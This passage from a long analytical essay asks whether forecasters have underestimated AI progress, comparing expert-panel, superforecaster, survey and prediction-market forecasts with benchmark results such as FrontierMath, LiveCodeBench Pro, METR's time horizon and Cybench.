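Other questions for 2030 concern American spending on computer research and development, labor force participation in wealthy countries, and the share of American output that comes from software and information services. These may be more informative than further benchmark questions because they measure AI's effects on the economy and do not all depend on language model scores. The tournament also asked for the best MATH and MMLU scores in 2030, but MATH is so close to saturation that its result can differ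 from current expectations by only a few points. That result can no longer show that the 2022 forecasts were too high, though it can add to the evidence that they were too low.

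## The same case on newer tests: the expert panel of 2025 and 2026

By 2025, AI systems scored close to the maximum on the mathematics and knowledge tests used in the first two contests, so finding out whether forecasters still underestimated AI required asking them about harder tests. The Forecasting Research Institute began doing this in June 2025 with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey planned to run for three years, according to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

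Panelists have since forecast METR's time horizon and scores on a mathematics test and a programming test. By September 2026, AI systems had reached the scores on both tests that the median expert expected for the end of 2030.

### How the panel works

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report on the first three surveys, or waves. The 339 experts who took part in at least one wave were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. More than half of the experts therefore study the economics or politics of AI rather than the systems themselves. The differences between the four kinds of expert were small and rarely statistically significant. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, many of whom had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies.

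The panel receives a survey of five or six questions about once a month. Experts are paid $2,000 for a full year, or about $167 a survey. Superforecasters are paid half as much, and members of the public get $8 a survey. The institute adds prizes for accuracy and for the best written reasoning. On a question about a benchmark score, each panelist gives a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. The result should fall between those two percentiles half of the time.

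Panelists work much faster than the XPT participants, who spent dozens of hours on their tournament. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, or about eight minutes a question, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. Those times may be too low, because the clock stops whenever someone leaves the survey page to look something up.

The experts who responded also differed from those the institute had invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents, while the share of employees of leading AI companies fell from 18% to 8%. Murphy and colleagues gave the underrepresented groups more weight to correct for this, and the results barely changed.

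| Question | Asked in | Median expert | Other groups | Best result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Summer 2025 | 31% | Superforecasters similar, public 27% | 40.7% (final) |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | Summer 2025 | 55% | Superforecasters similar, public 38% | 94% (September 2026) |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | Summer 2025 | 75% | Superforecasters similar, public 50% | 94% (September 2026) |
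| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2026 | November to December 2025 | 14% | Below 23% | 33% or 53% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2030 | November to December 2025 | 33% | A quarter of superforecasters at 60% or more | 33% or 53% |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | April to May 2026 | 3.4 hours | Superforecasters 3.5 hours, public 3 hours | 3.1 hours (May 2026) |

### FrontierMath

The FrontierMath question covered the three easiest of the benchmark's four difficulty tiers. When the institute wrote the question, OpenAI's o4-mini held the record with 19%.

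The forecasts for the end of 2025 were moderately low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the record then stood at 40.7%, about 10 points above the median expert's forecast. That was just inside the typical expert's middle range of 23% to 41%, and a calibrated forecaster would see a result that high about a quarter of the time. However, more than three quarters of the experts had medians below the actual score.

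Its size also depended on the last few weeks of the year. A Google model had raised the record to 29% in August, and the record was still 29% on 10 November, when Murphy and colleagues published their paper. If no developer had beaten that by New Year, the median expert would have been 2 points too high instead of 10 points too low. As with Minerva in 2022, one late jump determined the direction of the error.

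The later dates do not depend on timing in this way. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports a best score of 94% by September 2026. Benjamin Todd writes a newsletter on AI and joined the panel in August 2025. The 94% is 39 points above the median expert's forecast for the end of 2027 and just above 93%, the typical expert's 75th percentile for the end of 2030.

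The institute fits a beta curve, a flexible curve for quantities between 0% and 100%, to panelists' three numbers to get full distributions. A beta curve fitted to the experts' typical answers for 2027 (38%, 55% and 70%) puts a score of 94% at about the 98th percentile. In log-odds, the forecast for 2027 is already about 2.5 units too low, compared with 1.9 for the forecast of MATH in 2022.

Some of the rise during 2026 may come from changes to the test. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A system gets no credit for correctly solving a problem whose official answer is wrong, so the highest possible score on the old version may have been well below 100%. If it was impossible to score on any of the faulty problems, the maximum was 58%, only 3 points above the experts' median for 2027.

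But the experts did not know about the errors. When they wrote 55%, they meant that AI would solve about half of a sound set of problems, so the corrected test is closer to what they meant to forecast. The errors may also have lowered the 40.7% score at the end of 2025. If so, the experts had already underestimated what AI could do by more than 10 points.

Their written explanations show that some panelists had learned from earlier benchmarks. One noted that scores on MATH had risen from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023, and concluded that FrontierMath could plausibly reach 70% to 80% or more by 2028. Another noticed that the record was rising by about 5 points every couple of months and expected it to speed up as it approached 50%. These were among the higher forecasts, but by September 2026 the record had already reached 94%, 24 points above the bottom of the first panelist's range.

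Panelists with lower forecasts argued that the fastest progress was over, that good mathematical training data was scarce, or that companies had little reason to care about the benchmark. One of them, a mathematician, doubted that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics, arguing that it requires creativity that cannot come from patterns in language.

### A programming test with 15 problems

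LiveCodeBench Pro sorts its programming problems by difficulty. When it came out in June 2025, the best systems solved 53% of the medium problems but none of the hard ones without external tools, according to PPC Land's *New benchmark reveals AI coding limitations despite industry claims*. The panel forecast scores on the hard problems between 20 November and 20 December 2025.

The median expert expected a score of 14% by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The organisers concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress and linked this to the XPT results on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY.

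The evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look because, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out, the hard set had only 15 problems, each worth 6.7 points. At the time of the survey, four systems had solved one problem each and the rest had solved none. The median expert forecast 14% by the end of 2026, or about two problems, and 33% for 2030, or five. GPT-5.2 solved five, only about three more than the forecast for 2026.

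Luck matters a great deal on such a short test. A system that solves 14% of such problems on average would still solve five or more out of 15 about once in 20 attempts. If ten developers each had such a system, and their results were independent, there is about a 39% chance that at least one would solve five or more. The best reported score is the highest of many noisy results, and later, lower scores do not reduce it. Forecasters who knew the rule could have allowed for this, so they still got the question wrong. But a score of 33% on one set of 15 problems does not prove that AI had become more than twice as good at hard programming problems as they expected.

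The same reader gave another reason why the improvement was smaller than it looked. The four leading systems had not all solved the same problem, and together they had already solved three, so on this view GPT-5.2 added only two to the problems AI could solve. This is a fair point about AI as a whole, but the question asked about a single system's accuracy, and one system that solves five problems is more useful than four that together solve three.

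The Forecasting Research Institute's claim that the question will resolve at 33% or higher also depends on a single set of problems, the one for the third quarter of 2025, on which GPT-5.2 got its score. The institute acknowledges that scores may be lower on later sets, but reasons that the best score on any set will count. Under that rule, one easy quarter can raise the record permanently, much as one easy year helped the systems that won gold at the Olympiad. A question about the average score over all the 2026 sets could still resolve below 33%.

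Todd gives a different result, 53% by the end of 2025. Both figures are probably right. Five problems out of 15 is 33% and eight is 53%, so most likely another system, or a stronger version of the same one, solved three more problems within a few weeks. The best systems also scored 53% on the medium problems in June 2025, but Todd is probably not citing that score. It was five months old when the panel made its forecasts, and Todd's forecast of 23% for the end of 2026 would make little sense for problems on which AI had already scored more than twice as high.

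By either figure, the median expert's forecast for the end of 2026 was too low within weeks. The forecast for 2030 can now be exactly right only if the final record is 33%. If Todd's figure counts, that forecast is already 20 points too low.

### METR's time horizon

In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the institute asked about METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate rather than the usual 50%. The longest horizon on record at the time was 1.5 hours.

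In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among members of the public. The experts' figure implies a doubling about every seven months.

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart, with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The record had doubled in less than three weeks, though that interval reflects METR's publication schedule more than the pace of AI development. The record was already above the public's median forecast for December. It had to rise another 18 minutes in nearly eight months to pass the experts' median, and 24 minutes to pass the superforecasters'.

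This is weaker evidence of underprediction than the FrontierMath results, because the experts' and superforecasters' medians could still prove accurate. But it shows that even a question about the next eight months can be almost settled before the survey ends. A few panelists may also have answered after METR published the new figure, which would have raised the medians.

The panel's longer-range forecasts on the same measure were more cautious. Asked when a system would reach 8 hours, the median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, the reverse of 2022. They had also raised their expectations more during the panel's first nine months. On a ten-level scale of how much AI will change society by 2040, the average superforecaster who answered both times rose by 0.39 levels and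 the average expert by 0.20.

In a wave published on 23 February 2026, the panel also forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with human forecasters. Good Judgment, the company that selects superforecasters, objected to the institute's summary of the answers, arguing in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that "bullish" is the wrong word for what superforecasters wrote.

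Five months later, in July, the institute announced that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on the benchmark, as Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* reports. Parity here means that the institute found no statistically significant difference between them, so AI agents have not yet been shown to do better and the question remains open.

The panel's ninth and tenth waves covered other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes and cybercrime, and the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers possible benefits such as longer lives.

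### Todd's review

On 24 October 2026, Todd published the broadest case for persistent underprediction. He compared 18 months of forecasts with the outcomes and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress, with the partial exception of the heads of AI companies. He thought superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less.

The panel's benchmark forecasts support the general claim better than they support that ranking. Superforecasters and experts gave similar answers on FrontierMath, and the superforecasters' median for METR's time horizon was slightly higher than the experts'. The public gave the lowest forecasts on both. The ranking does fit the XPT, and Todd adds an example from business. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had already reached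 $100 billion in July.

He also scored five of the forecasts he made as a panelist, which he describes as formal but rushed:

| Subject | Todd's median | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32%, then 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 6 hours at the end of 2026 | On track, in his view |
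| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | $225 billion a year at the end of 2026 | Probably lower, in his view |

Todd says his 32% forecast for FrontierMath was for the end of 2026, but the panel's question asked only about 2025, 2027 and 2030. The 32% was most likely his answer for the end of 2025, which would make it one point higher than the median expert's forecast and about 9 points too low. If it was for 2026, it was at least 62 points too low.

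He counts three of the five forecasts as inside his intervals and the other two as much too slow. If his intervals are the 25th-to-75th percentile ranges that the panel collects, a calibrated forecaster would expect two or three of five results to fall inside, so his score is normal. Both misses were low, which would happen by chance a quarter of the time. Most of the evidence that he forecast poorly is therefore the size of those misses, which he blames mainly on not trusting that the faster progress since 2024 would continue.

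Revenue is the only subject on which he may have been too optimistic. Yet he notes that even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI development, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. He estimates that events overall have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, so a forecast can be too fast overall and still too low on one measure. He also agreed with most forecasters that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and he thinks this was right.

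Todd's most striking example of underprediction is a mathematical result rather than a benchmark score. In the panel's second wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that by 2027 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics. The median was 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

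Mathematicians have not formally validated the solution, and Todd thinks that could take several years. Some panelists had given low probabilities because of this delay, since the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. If the solution holds up, an event that experts gave a 10% chance will have happened, which is not surprising on its own because one in ten such events should happen. It would also support the FrontierMath result rather than count as a separate case, because both come from AI's rapid improvement in mathematics.

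### Forecasts that events have already passed

Todd wrote his review before most of the panel's questions had closed, which makes underprediction easier to see than overprediction. Because a record cannot fall, a forecast is certain to be too low as soon as the best score passes it, but it can't be confirmed as too high until the question closes, since a new system might still reach it.

Suppose an unbiased forecaster answers ten questions due on 31 December 2026, and five results end up above her medians and five below. By October the record might have passed four of her medians. A reviewer would then see four forecasts that were too low and none that were too high, entirely because of the date of the review.

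The fairest evidence therefore comes from questions that have closed. Two of the questions Todd discusses had closed by October 2026. For FrontierMath at the end of 2025, the median expert forecast was about 10 points too low. For the share of work done with AI help, Todd reports that most forecasters expected 4% by the end of 2025 and that the actual share was 5.7%.

The second miss may be partly the organisers' fault. Murphy and colleagues disclose that panelists saw a starting value of 2%, taken from an early version of an economics paper. From that starting value, a forecast of 4% meant that AI use would double in about a year. A later version of the paper gave a range whose midpoint was 4.1% for November 2024. If the 5.7% comes from the same revised series, AI use rose by about 40%, so the forecasters underestimated its level but overestimated its growth.

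The date of the review cannot explain the long-range misses on benchmarks, though. An unbiased forecaster will see some of her medians passed early, but usually not long before the date. AI systems passed the median expert's FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2030 more than four years early, and reached the LiveCodeBench Pro forecast for the same date almost five years early. The LiveCodeBench Pro example is weaker evidence because it rests on a small set of problems. Two tests are also a small sample, and they are not independent.

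The questions due at the end of 2026 will be more informative, because they will also reveal forecasts that were too high. Todd's revenue forecast may be one of these. For METR's time horizon, he expected 6 hours and the panel's three groups expected between 3 and 3.5, so a result near 4.5 hours would mean his forecast was too high and all of theirs were too low.

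## The case that informed forecasters are now about right

The expert panel's long-range forecasts for FrontierMath were far too low, but some other forecasts of AI scores made after 2021 were much more accurate. Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, and both results were near the middle of his distributions. In a survey about 2025 by the website AI Digest, the median forecasts were almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks and too high on a third. Some observers conclude that the first contest went wrong because its entrants had little practice and old information, and that people who make formal forecasts and know the latest results no longer have a consistent bias.

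### Steinhardt's forecasts for June 2023

On 17 July 2022, Steinhardt published forecasts of the best reported scores on MATH and MMLU for 30 June 2023. The Metaculus crowd was already forecasting the same scores, and Hypermind accepted new forecasts of them until 14 August.

| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Record in July 2022 | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Hypermind median (July) | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt's median | About 73% | About 83% |
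| Metaculus median | 74% | About 83% |
| Result in June 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Steinhardt slightly overestimated progress on MATH, where the result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and slightly underestimated it on MMLU, where the result fell at the 66th. He ranked the Metaculus crowd a little ahead of himself because it was somewhat more optimistic and his larger error was underestimating progress on MMLU.

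Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, where the result fell inside a fairly narrow distribution. On MMLU, their July median was 14 points too low, and the result was far outside their final distribution. Four weeks before Hypermind's deadline, Steinhardt publicly pointed out that the median was even below the 74.2% he had calculated for Minerva and Chinchilla combined. Hypermind had run a contest on the same benchmark a year earlier, though possibly with different entrants. One person who took part in both the Hypermind contest and the XPT thought Hypermind's forecasters were simply less informed.

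He had stayed out of the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Everyone else was partly forecasting when OpenAI would publish a result that already existed.

### How he arrived at the MATH forecast

Steinhardt published his reasoning along with his numbers, so readers can check whether he was right for the right reasons. He and his research group used several methods to forecast MATH scores.

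Steinhardt based the forecast partly on the trend in the record score on MATH, which had risen by about 2.9 points a month and would have reached 85.1% by June 2023 at that rate. On other benchmarks, however, progress had usually slowed after an early leap. Steinhardt therefore guessed that MATH scores would improve at 60% of their previous speed, which gave a forecast of 71%, within 1.4 points of the result.

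Steinhardt also considered how often researchers publish. He counted six language models since the start of 2019 that had set records across many tests, or about 1.7 a year, and guessed that large projects aimed at mathematics would appear about 1.1 times a year. If such papers arrive at random at those rates, the chance of a year without any is 18% for the first kind and 33% for the second. Multiplying the two gives a 6% chance of a year with neither. Steinhardt put the chance of no significant progress higher, at about 12%, because quiet years for the two kinds would probably coincide and because the developers of a new model might not test it on MATH.

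The group also listed specific ways to improve on Minerva. The most promising was a better method than majority voting for choosing among a model's answers. When a smaller version of Minerva made 256 attempts at each problem, at least one was correct on 68% of problems or more. Steinhardt estimated that the largest version could reach about 80%. A method that reliably picked out the correct attempt could therefore have added more than 25 points without improving the model.

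After June 2023, he estimated how much each change had contributed. The new record came from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a paper in which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-4 extra training on mathematics.

| Source of improvement | Gain he expected in July 2022 | Gain he credited in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Better choice among many answers | 8 points, up to 25 | None that counted |
| More mathematical text in the extra training | About 5 | −1 |
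| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, up to 10 | 8 |
| Amount of training text better matched to the model's size | 4, but unlikely to happen | 4 |
| A larger model | About 2, if it happened | 5 |
| More general training data | Not on his list | 2 |
| Total | More than 14 "easy to imagine" | 18 |

(The record rose by 19.3 points, slightly more than the 18 he divided up.)

His total was about right partly because errors in the individual items cancelled out. The largest item on his list, a better way of choosing among answers, contributed nothing to the official score. Lightman and colleagues developed one worth about 10 points, but it relied on training data that the question's rules excluded. If it had counted, the record would have been around 80%, above both his median and Metaculus's, though still below Metaculus's 75th percentile of 83%.

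He also overlooked that larger models usually train on more data and that a new record-holder can be worse than the old one in some respects. GPT-4's extra mathematical training used 1.5 billion tokens (fragments of words), compared with Minerva's 26 billion.

This breakdown of the causes is mostly guesswork, because nobody ran an experiment to separate them. The 8 points for reasoning are the best example. Lightman and colleagues had trained GPT-4 on some of its own correct solutions, but only to make the layout uniform. Steinhardt credited this step with a large gain because a similar technique had raised scores on GSM8K, a test of simpler mathematics, from 74% to 82%. He called his reasoning "good but not great", which seems fair, since most of the causes he named did contribute.

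On MMLU he had more data and relied more on trends. The record had been rising by about 1.2 points a month. At three quarters of that rate, it would go from 74.2% to 85%. Adding up the improvements he could think of gave 79.2%. He chose a median near 83%. He expected most of the gain to come from larger general-purpose models, and it did. GPT-4 set the record with an ordinary prompt containing five sample questions, without extra training for the test or tools for looking up facts.

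### How much came from practice and how much from information

Two good forecasts are weak evidence of skill. If the results were independent, a calibrated forecaster would see both land in the middle half of her distributions a quarter of the time. A forecaster whose medians were always one standard deviation too low would still see this about one time in ten, assuming normal distributions. But the results were not independent, because GPT-4 set both records. Metaculus and Steinhardt also don't count as two separate successes, because Steinhardt raised his MATH forecast after looking at the Metaculus one.

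Steinhardt thinks effort explains much of the difference between the experts' formal 2022 forecasts and the informal guesses he remembered, since the experts who wrote down numbers also had a small financial incentive to be accurate. He allows that selection also played a part, because experts who volunteer to register forecasts are more likely to be good at forecasting.

He also credits practice for his willingness to use wide intervals. For the 2024 MATH score, his median was 80.7% and his 95th percentile was 97.5%. The XPT's domain experts had almost the same median but a 95th percentile of 95%. The result fell below both limits, so the experts' narrower range was wide enough. His extra caution had seemed wise in August 2023, when the Metaculus crowd gave a 7% chance to a score above his limit and about twice that to one above theirs.

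New information alone can explain most of the improvement since 2021. Adding the yearly log-odds gain that Hypermind's 2021 forecasters expected on MATH to Minerva's actual score gives a forecast of 65% for June 2023, less than 5 points below the result. Hypermind's second group of forecasters, who knew about Minerva, had a median forecast of 64.1%. Learning one published score was therefore enough to reduce the error from about 49 points to about 5, even with no change in the expected rate of progress.

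This supports the view that informed forecasters do better, but knowing the current record helps most just after a large jump and gives no warning of the next one. In July 2022, for example, the Metaculus crowd forecast a score of 88% on MATH by June 2025. The record was already 94.8% at the start of 2025, so the forecast was at least about 7 points too low, if the two questions counted the same scores. That error is much smaller than the first contest's error of more than 40 points for the same date, but both forecasts were too low.

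### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The second main piece of evidence is a survey that covered many more people and a wider range of tests. AI Digest ran it with researchers from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Every question was optional.

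Respondents came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. According to Epoch AI, which reviewed the results with the organisers, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. They were informed in that they followed AI closely, but they were not typical of experts, and even less typical of the public.

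| Benchmark | Best score shown to respondents | Median forecast | Result at the end of 2025 | Result minus forecast | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points | 86% |
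| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points | 77% |

On RE-Bench, a system scores 0 if it does no better than the code it starts from and 1 if it matches a strong engineer's solution, so scores above 1 are possible.

Four of the five results were above the median forecast. If forecasts were unbiased and the questions independent, at least four would be above it about 19% of the time. On the four percentage tests, the forecasts were too low by 6.5 points on average, compared with 11.6 points in the first contest. The largest miss in log-odds was about 1.0, on Cybench, roughly half the MATH miss in 2022. These forecasts were clearly better, despite a slightly longer lead time.

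The last column is the strongest evidence for this view. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of forecasters' 80% intervals contained the result, almost exactly as expected if they were calibrated. In the first contest, the MATH and MMLU results were both outside the 90% intervals. However, only about 130 to 150 people gave a valid interval on each question, and they may have been the more practised forecasters. The nearly 700 intervals also concern only five results. If Epoch AI calculated the OSWorld percentage before a late correction to that benchmark's result, the true share is probably lower.

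Epoch AI described the median OSWorld forecast as fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%, but the organisers later corrected the result to 72.6%, which doubled the error. For RE-Bench, the 1.13 came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested, in which case that median forecast was also too low.

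### An accurate median from two groups that were wrong

Few respondents' forecasts for FrontierMath were close to 40%, although the survey's combined forecast of 40% looks like its best. On 20 December, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, compared with a previous record of 2%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. Combining the two groups produced 40%, much as the pooled forecasts of the three students in Gneiting and colleagues' example look calibrated although each student is wrong.

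The people who answered before the announcement were already following AI closely, yet o3 passed their median forecast for the end of 2025 before the end of 2024. Within days, the announcement corrected this underestimate but led to a smaller overestimate. Part of the overestimate may come from the 24% score, which OpenAI measured itself. The question was resolved using Epoch AI's measurements, and the highest score Epoch AI later recorded for o3 was 18.7%.

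Even careful observers made forecasts that were too high after o3. The Epoch AI researcher who wrote the review predicted in May 2025 that the record would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year, and still thinks a forecast of 75% would not have been unreasonable. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a system that could handle both would score about 75%. In practice, a problem's level did not determine whether AI could solve it. Systems could sometimes guess the answer to a hard problem with an informal argument.

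By autumn, forecasters had become too pessimistic again. Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, ran a market on the survey's question, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* In late October, traders gave a 57% chance to a score below 35% and a 27% chance to a score of 40% or more. The late jump that made the expert panel's forecasts too low came soon afterwards. This was not a serious miss, because an outcome given a 27% chance should happen fairly often. But the traders' central forecast was further from the result than the survey respondents' was, even though the traders had ten months' more information.

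### Why respondents missed on Cybench and SWE-bench

Only a few dozen people explained their forecasts for Cybench, and Epoch AI found two common reasons for the low ones. Some respondents emphasised how hard the tasks were instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a system that does well on a hacking test draws attention as a possible danger. Companies published high scores anyway, including the 82%, which Anthropic reported after Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks it attempted.

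The organisers also contributed to the error by telling respondents that the best score was 35%. Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If respondents had started from 45% and expected the same gain in log-odds, their median would have been about 71%, and they would have missed by 11 points instead of 20. Much of the apparent pessimism about cybersecurity was therefore probably due to out-of-date information.

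Forecasters instead overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, with a median forecast of 88% against an actual 80.9%. Respondents argued that the tasks suited the new reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and that companies were working hard to raise their scores on this test. Some added that the score had reached the steep part of the usual S-shaped curve. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and finds it puzzling that the score rose no higher. One clue is that all the systems Epoch AI had run on the test had together solved 87% of the problems, so a single system would have had to solve slightly more than all of them combined to reach the median forecast.

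These explanations suggest that forecasts for different tests need different corrections. Respondents should have trusted the trend more on Cybench and less on SWE-bench Verified. Raising every forecast would have made the SWE-bench Verified forecast worse.

### Optimists and sceptics did equally well

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later. Their average score was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the others, on a scale where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). If AI progress always outran expectations, the group with the higher expectations should have scored better.

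The first group did forecast higher scores, at least on FrontierMath. Higher forecasts would have helped them on Cybench and OSWorld but hurt them on SWE-bench Verified. Results for the AI Futures Project's own staff, who are known for expecting very fast progress, show both effects. According to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the three who agreed to share their names finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did especially well on Cybench, but their worst forecasts were too high, on SWE-bench Verified for one and on RE-Bench for the other two.

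Ajeya Cotra, who wrote *Language models surprised us*, finished third. She registered her forecasts on 13 December, a week before o3 was announced, and later reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. She believed she had previously underestimated benchmark scores. Forecasters who correct for a known tendency to guess too low can therefore end up slightly too high.

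The median respondent was about right on benchmarks and expected human-level AI in 2030, but the organisers noted that it would be naive to conclude from this that AI was on course for 2030. People who expected it later forecast the benchmarks just as well as those who expected it sooner. Forecasters can agree on next year's scores and still disagree about how much those scores matter. The median respondent was also less accurate on revenue, forecasting $16 billion for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, about half the actual $30.4 billion.

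The respondents chose to take part because the subject interested them, and most already expected rapid progress. In a year when AI improved quickly, that expectation may have helped them as much as any forecasting skill. The expert panel answered the same FrontierMath question in summer 2025, at least five months after the survey closed, and its median was 31%. The enthusiasts were therefore more accurate than a paid panel with more recent information. But their 40% was an average of two groups, each of which missed the result by about as much as the panel's 10 points, or by more.

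### The 2026 edition

The organisers ran the survey again for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. The new questions cover benchmark scores, company revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up people's work (uplift). Two of the questions have counterparts on Manifold, where traders kept updating their forecasts after the survey closed.

One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one number. The index stood at 154 in January, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 169, close to its usual growth of 15.5 points a year. In April, the odds on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* implied a median of about 174. GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that set the latest record, scored 167 in September, according to Epoch AI. At the usual pace, the index would finish the year at about 172, within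 three points of both forecasts.

The other question is how quickly METR's 50% time horizon doubles. The organisers fit a straight line to the logarithm of the record horizons from the last 12 months. In March, Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* had a median of just under four months. One trader calculated that the question would resolve at 3.7 months if METR published nothing more, so the crowd mostly expected the recent pace to continue.

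Individual forecasts of the horizon have fared worse. When the record was 4 hours 49 minutes, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance to anything below 15 hours. Within about two months, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. In May, METR estimated the horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 16 hours or more and warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Cotra's 24-hour median could therefore turn out too low without anyone knowing by how much.

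The AI Futures Project was also surprised by how fast AI agents improved at programming. Its staff had made some of the most aggressive forecasts for 2025, and two of them had overestimated scores on RE-Bench. But by April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that progress over the previous three to five months had been faster than the staff expected.

AI has improved faster at mathematics than the overall index suggested. In January, Cotra calculated that an index of 169 corresponded to about 85% on the easier three tiers of FrontierMath, but guessed that the real score would be nearer 80% because progress slows near the top. By September the record was 94% on the corrected version of the test, although the index had not yet reached 169. She had also thought it about 80% likely that AI would still be unable to write from scratch a publishable paper for a top journal in mathematics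 or theoretical computer science. This summer she decided that this forecast had failed, but when she looked more closely in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she found the case more ambiguous.

The uplift question may be the hardest to judge. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a median estimate that AI now doubles coding speed. The evidence behind that estimate ranges from a METR study that found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thinks is too low, to a survey of Anthropic's staff that found an average of 4 times. Forecasters who expected 1.5 times could be too high or far too low, depending on which measurement the organisers use.

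## The case that errors run in both directions

Forecasters overestimated progress on adversarial robustness in 2022 and on SWE-bench Verified in 2025. Some observers think such overestimates are about as typical as the famous underestimate on MATH. They argue that nobody has shown a general bias towards predicting slow progress, because the large underestimates come from a few tests of language models, and forecasts on other AI questions have often been too high. The evidence is mostly a set of Metaculus questions that closed before Hypermind's contest opened, plus a scenario of very fast progress that its authors later graded.

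### Early questions on Metaculus

In July 2021, Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, compared forecasts with results on 64 AI questions that Metaculus had resolved. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) uses the crowd's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, since the answer often becomes obvious near the end.

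Forty-one of the questions asked whether some development would happen by a given date, usually within a few months. The crowd's probabilities implied that about 17.5 of the developments would happen, and 11 did. If the crowd were calibrated and the questions independent, 11 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. The real chance is somewhat higher because one advance in AI can settle several questions. The more sceptical forecasters did better. Under the crowd's 25th-percentile probabilities, the chance of 11 or fewer was 25%.

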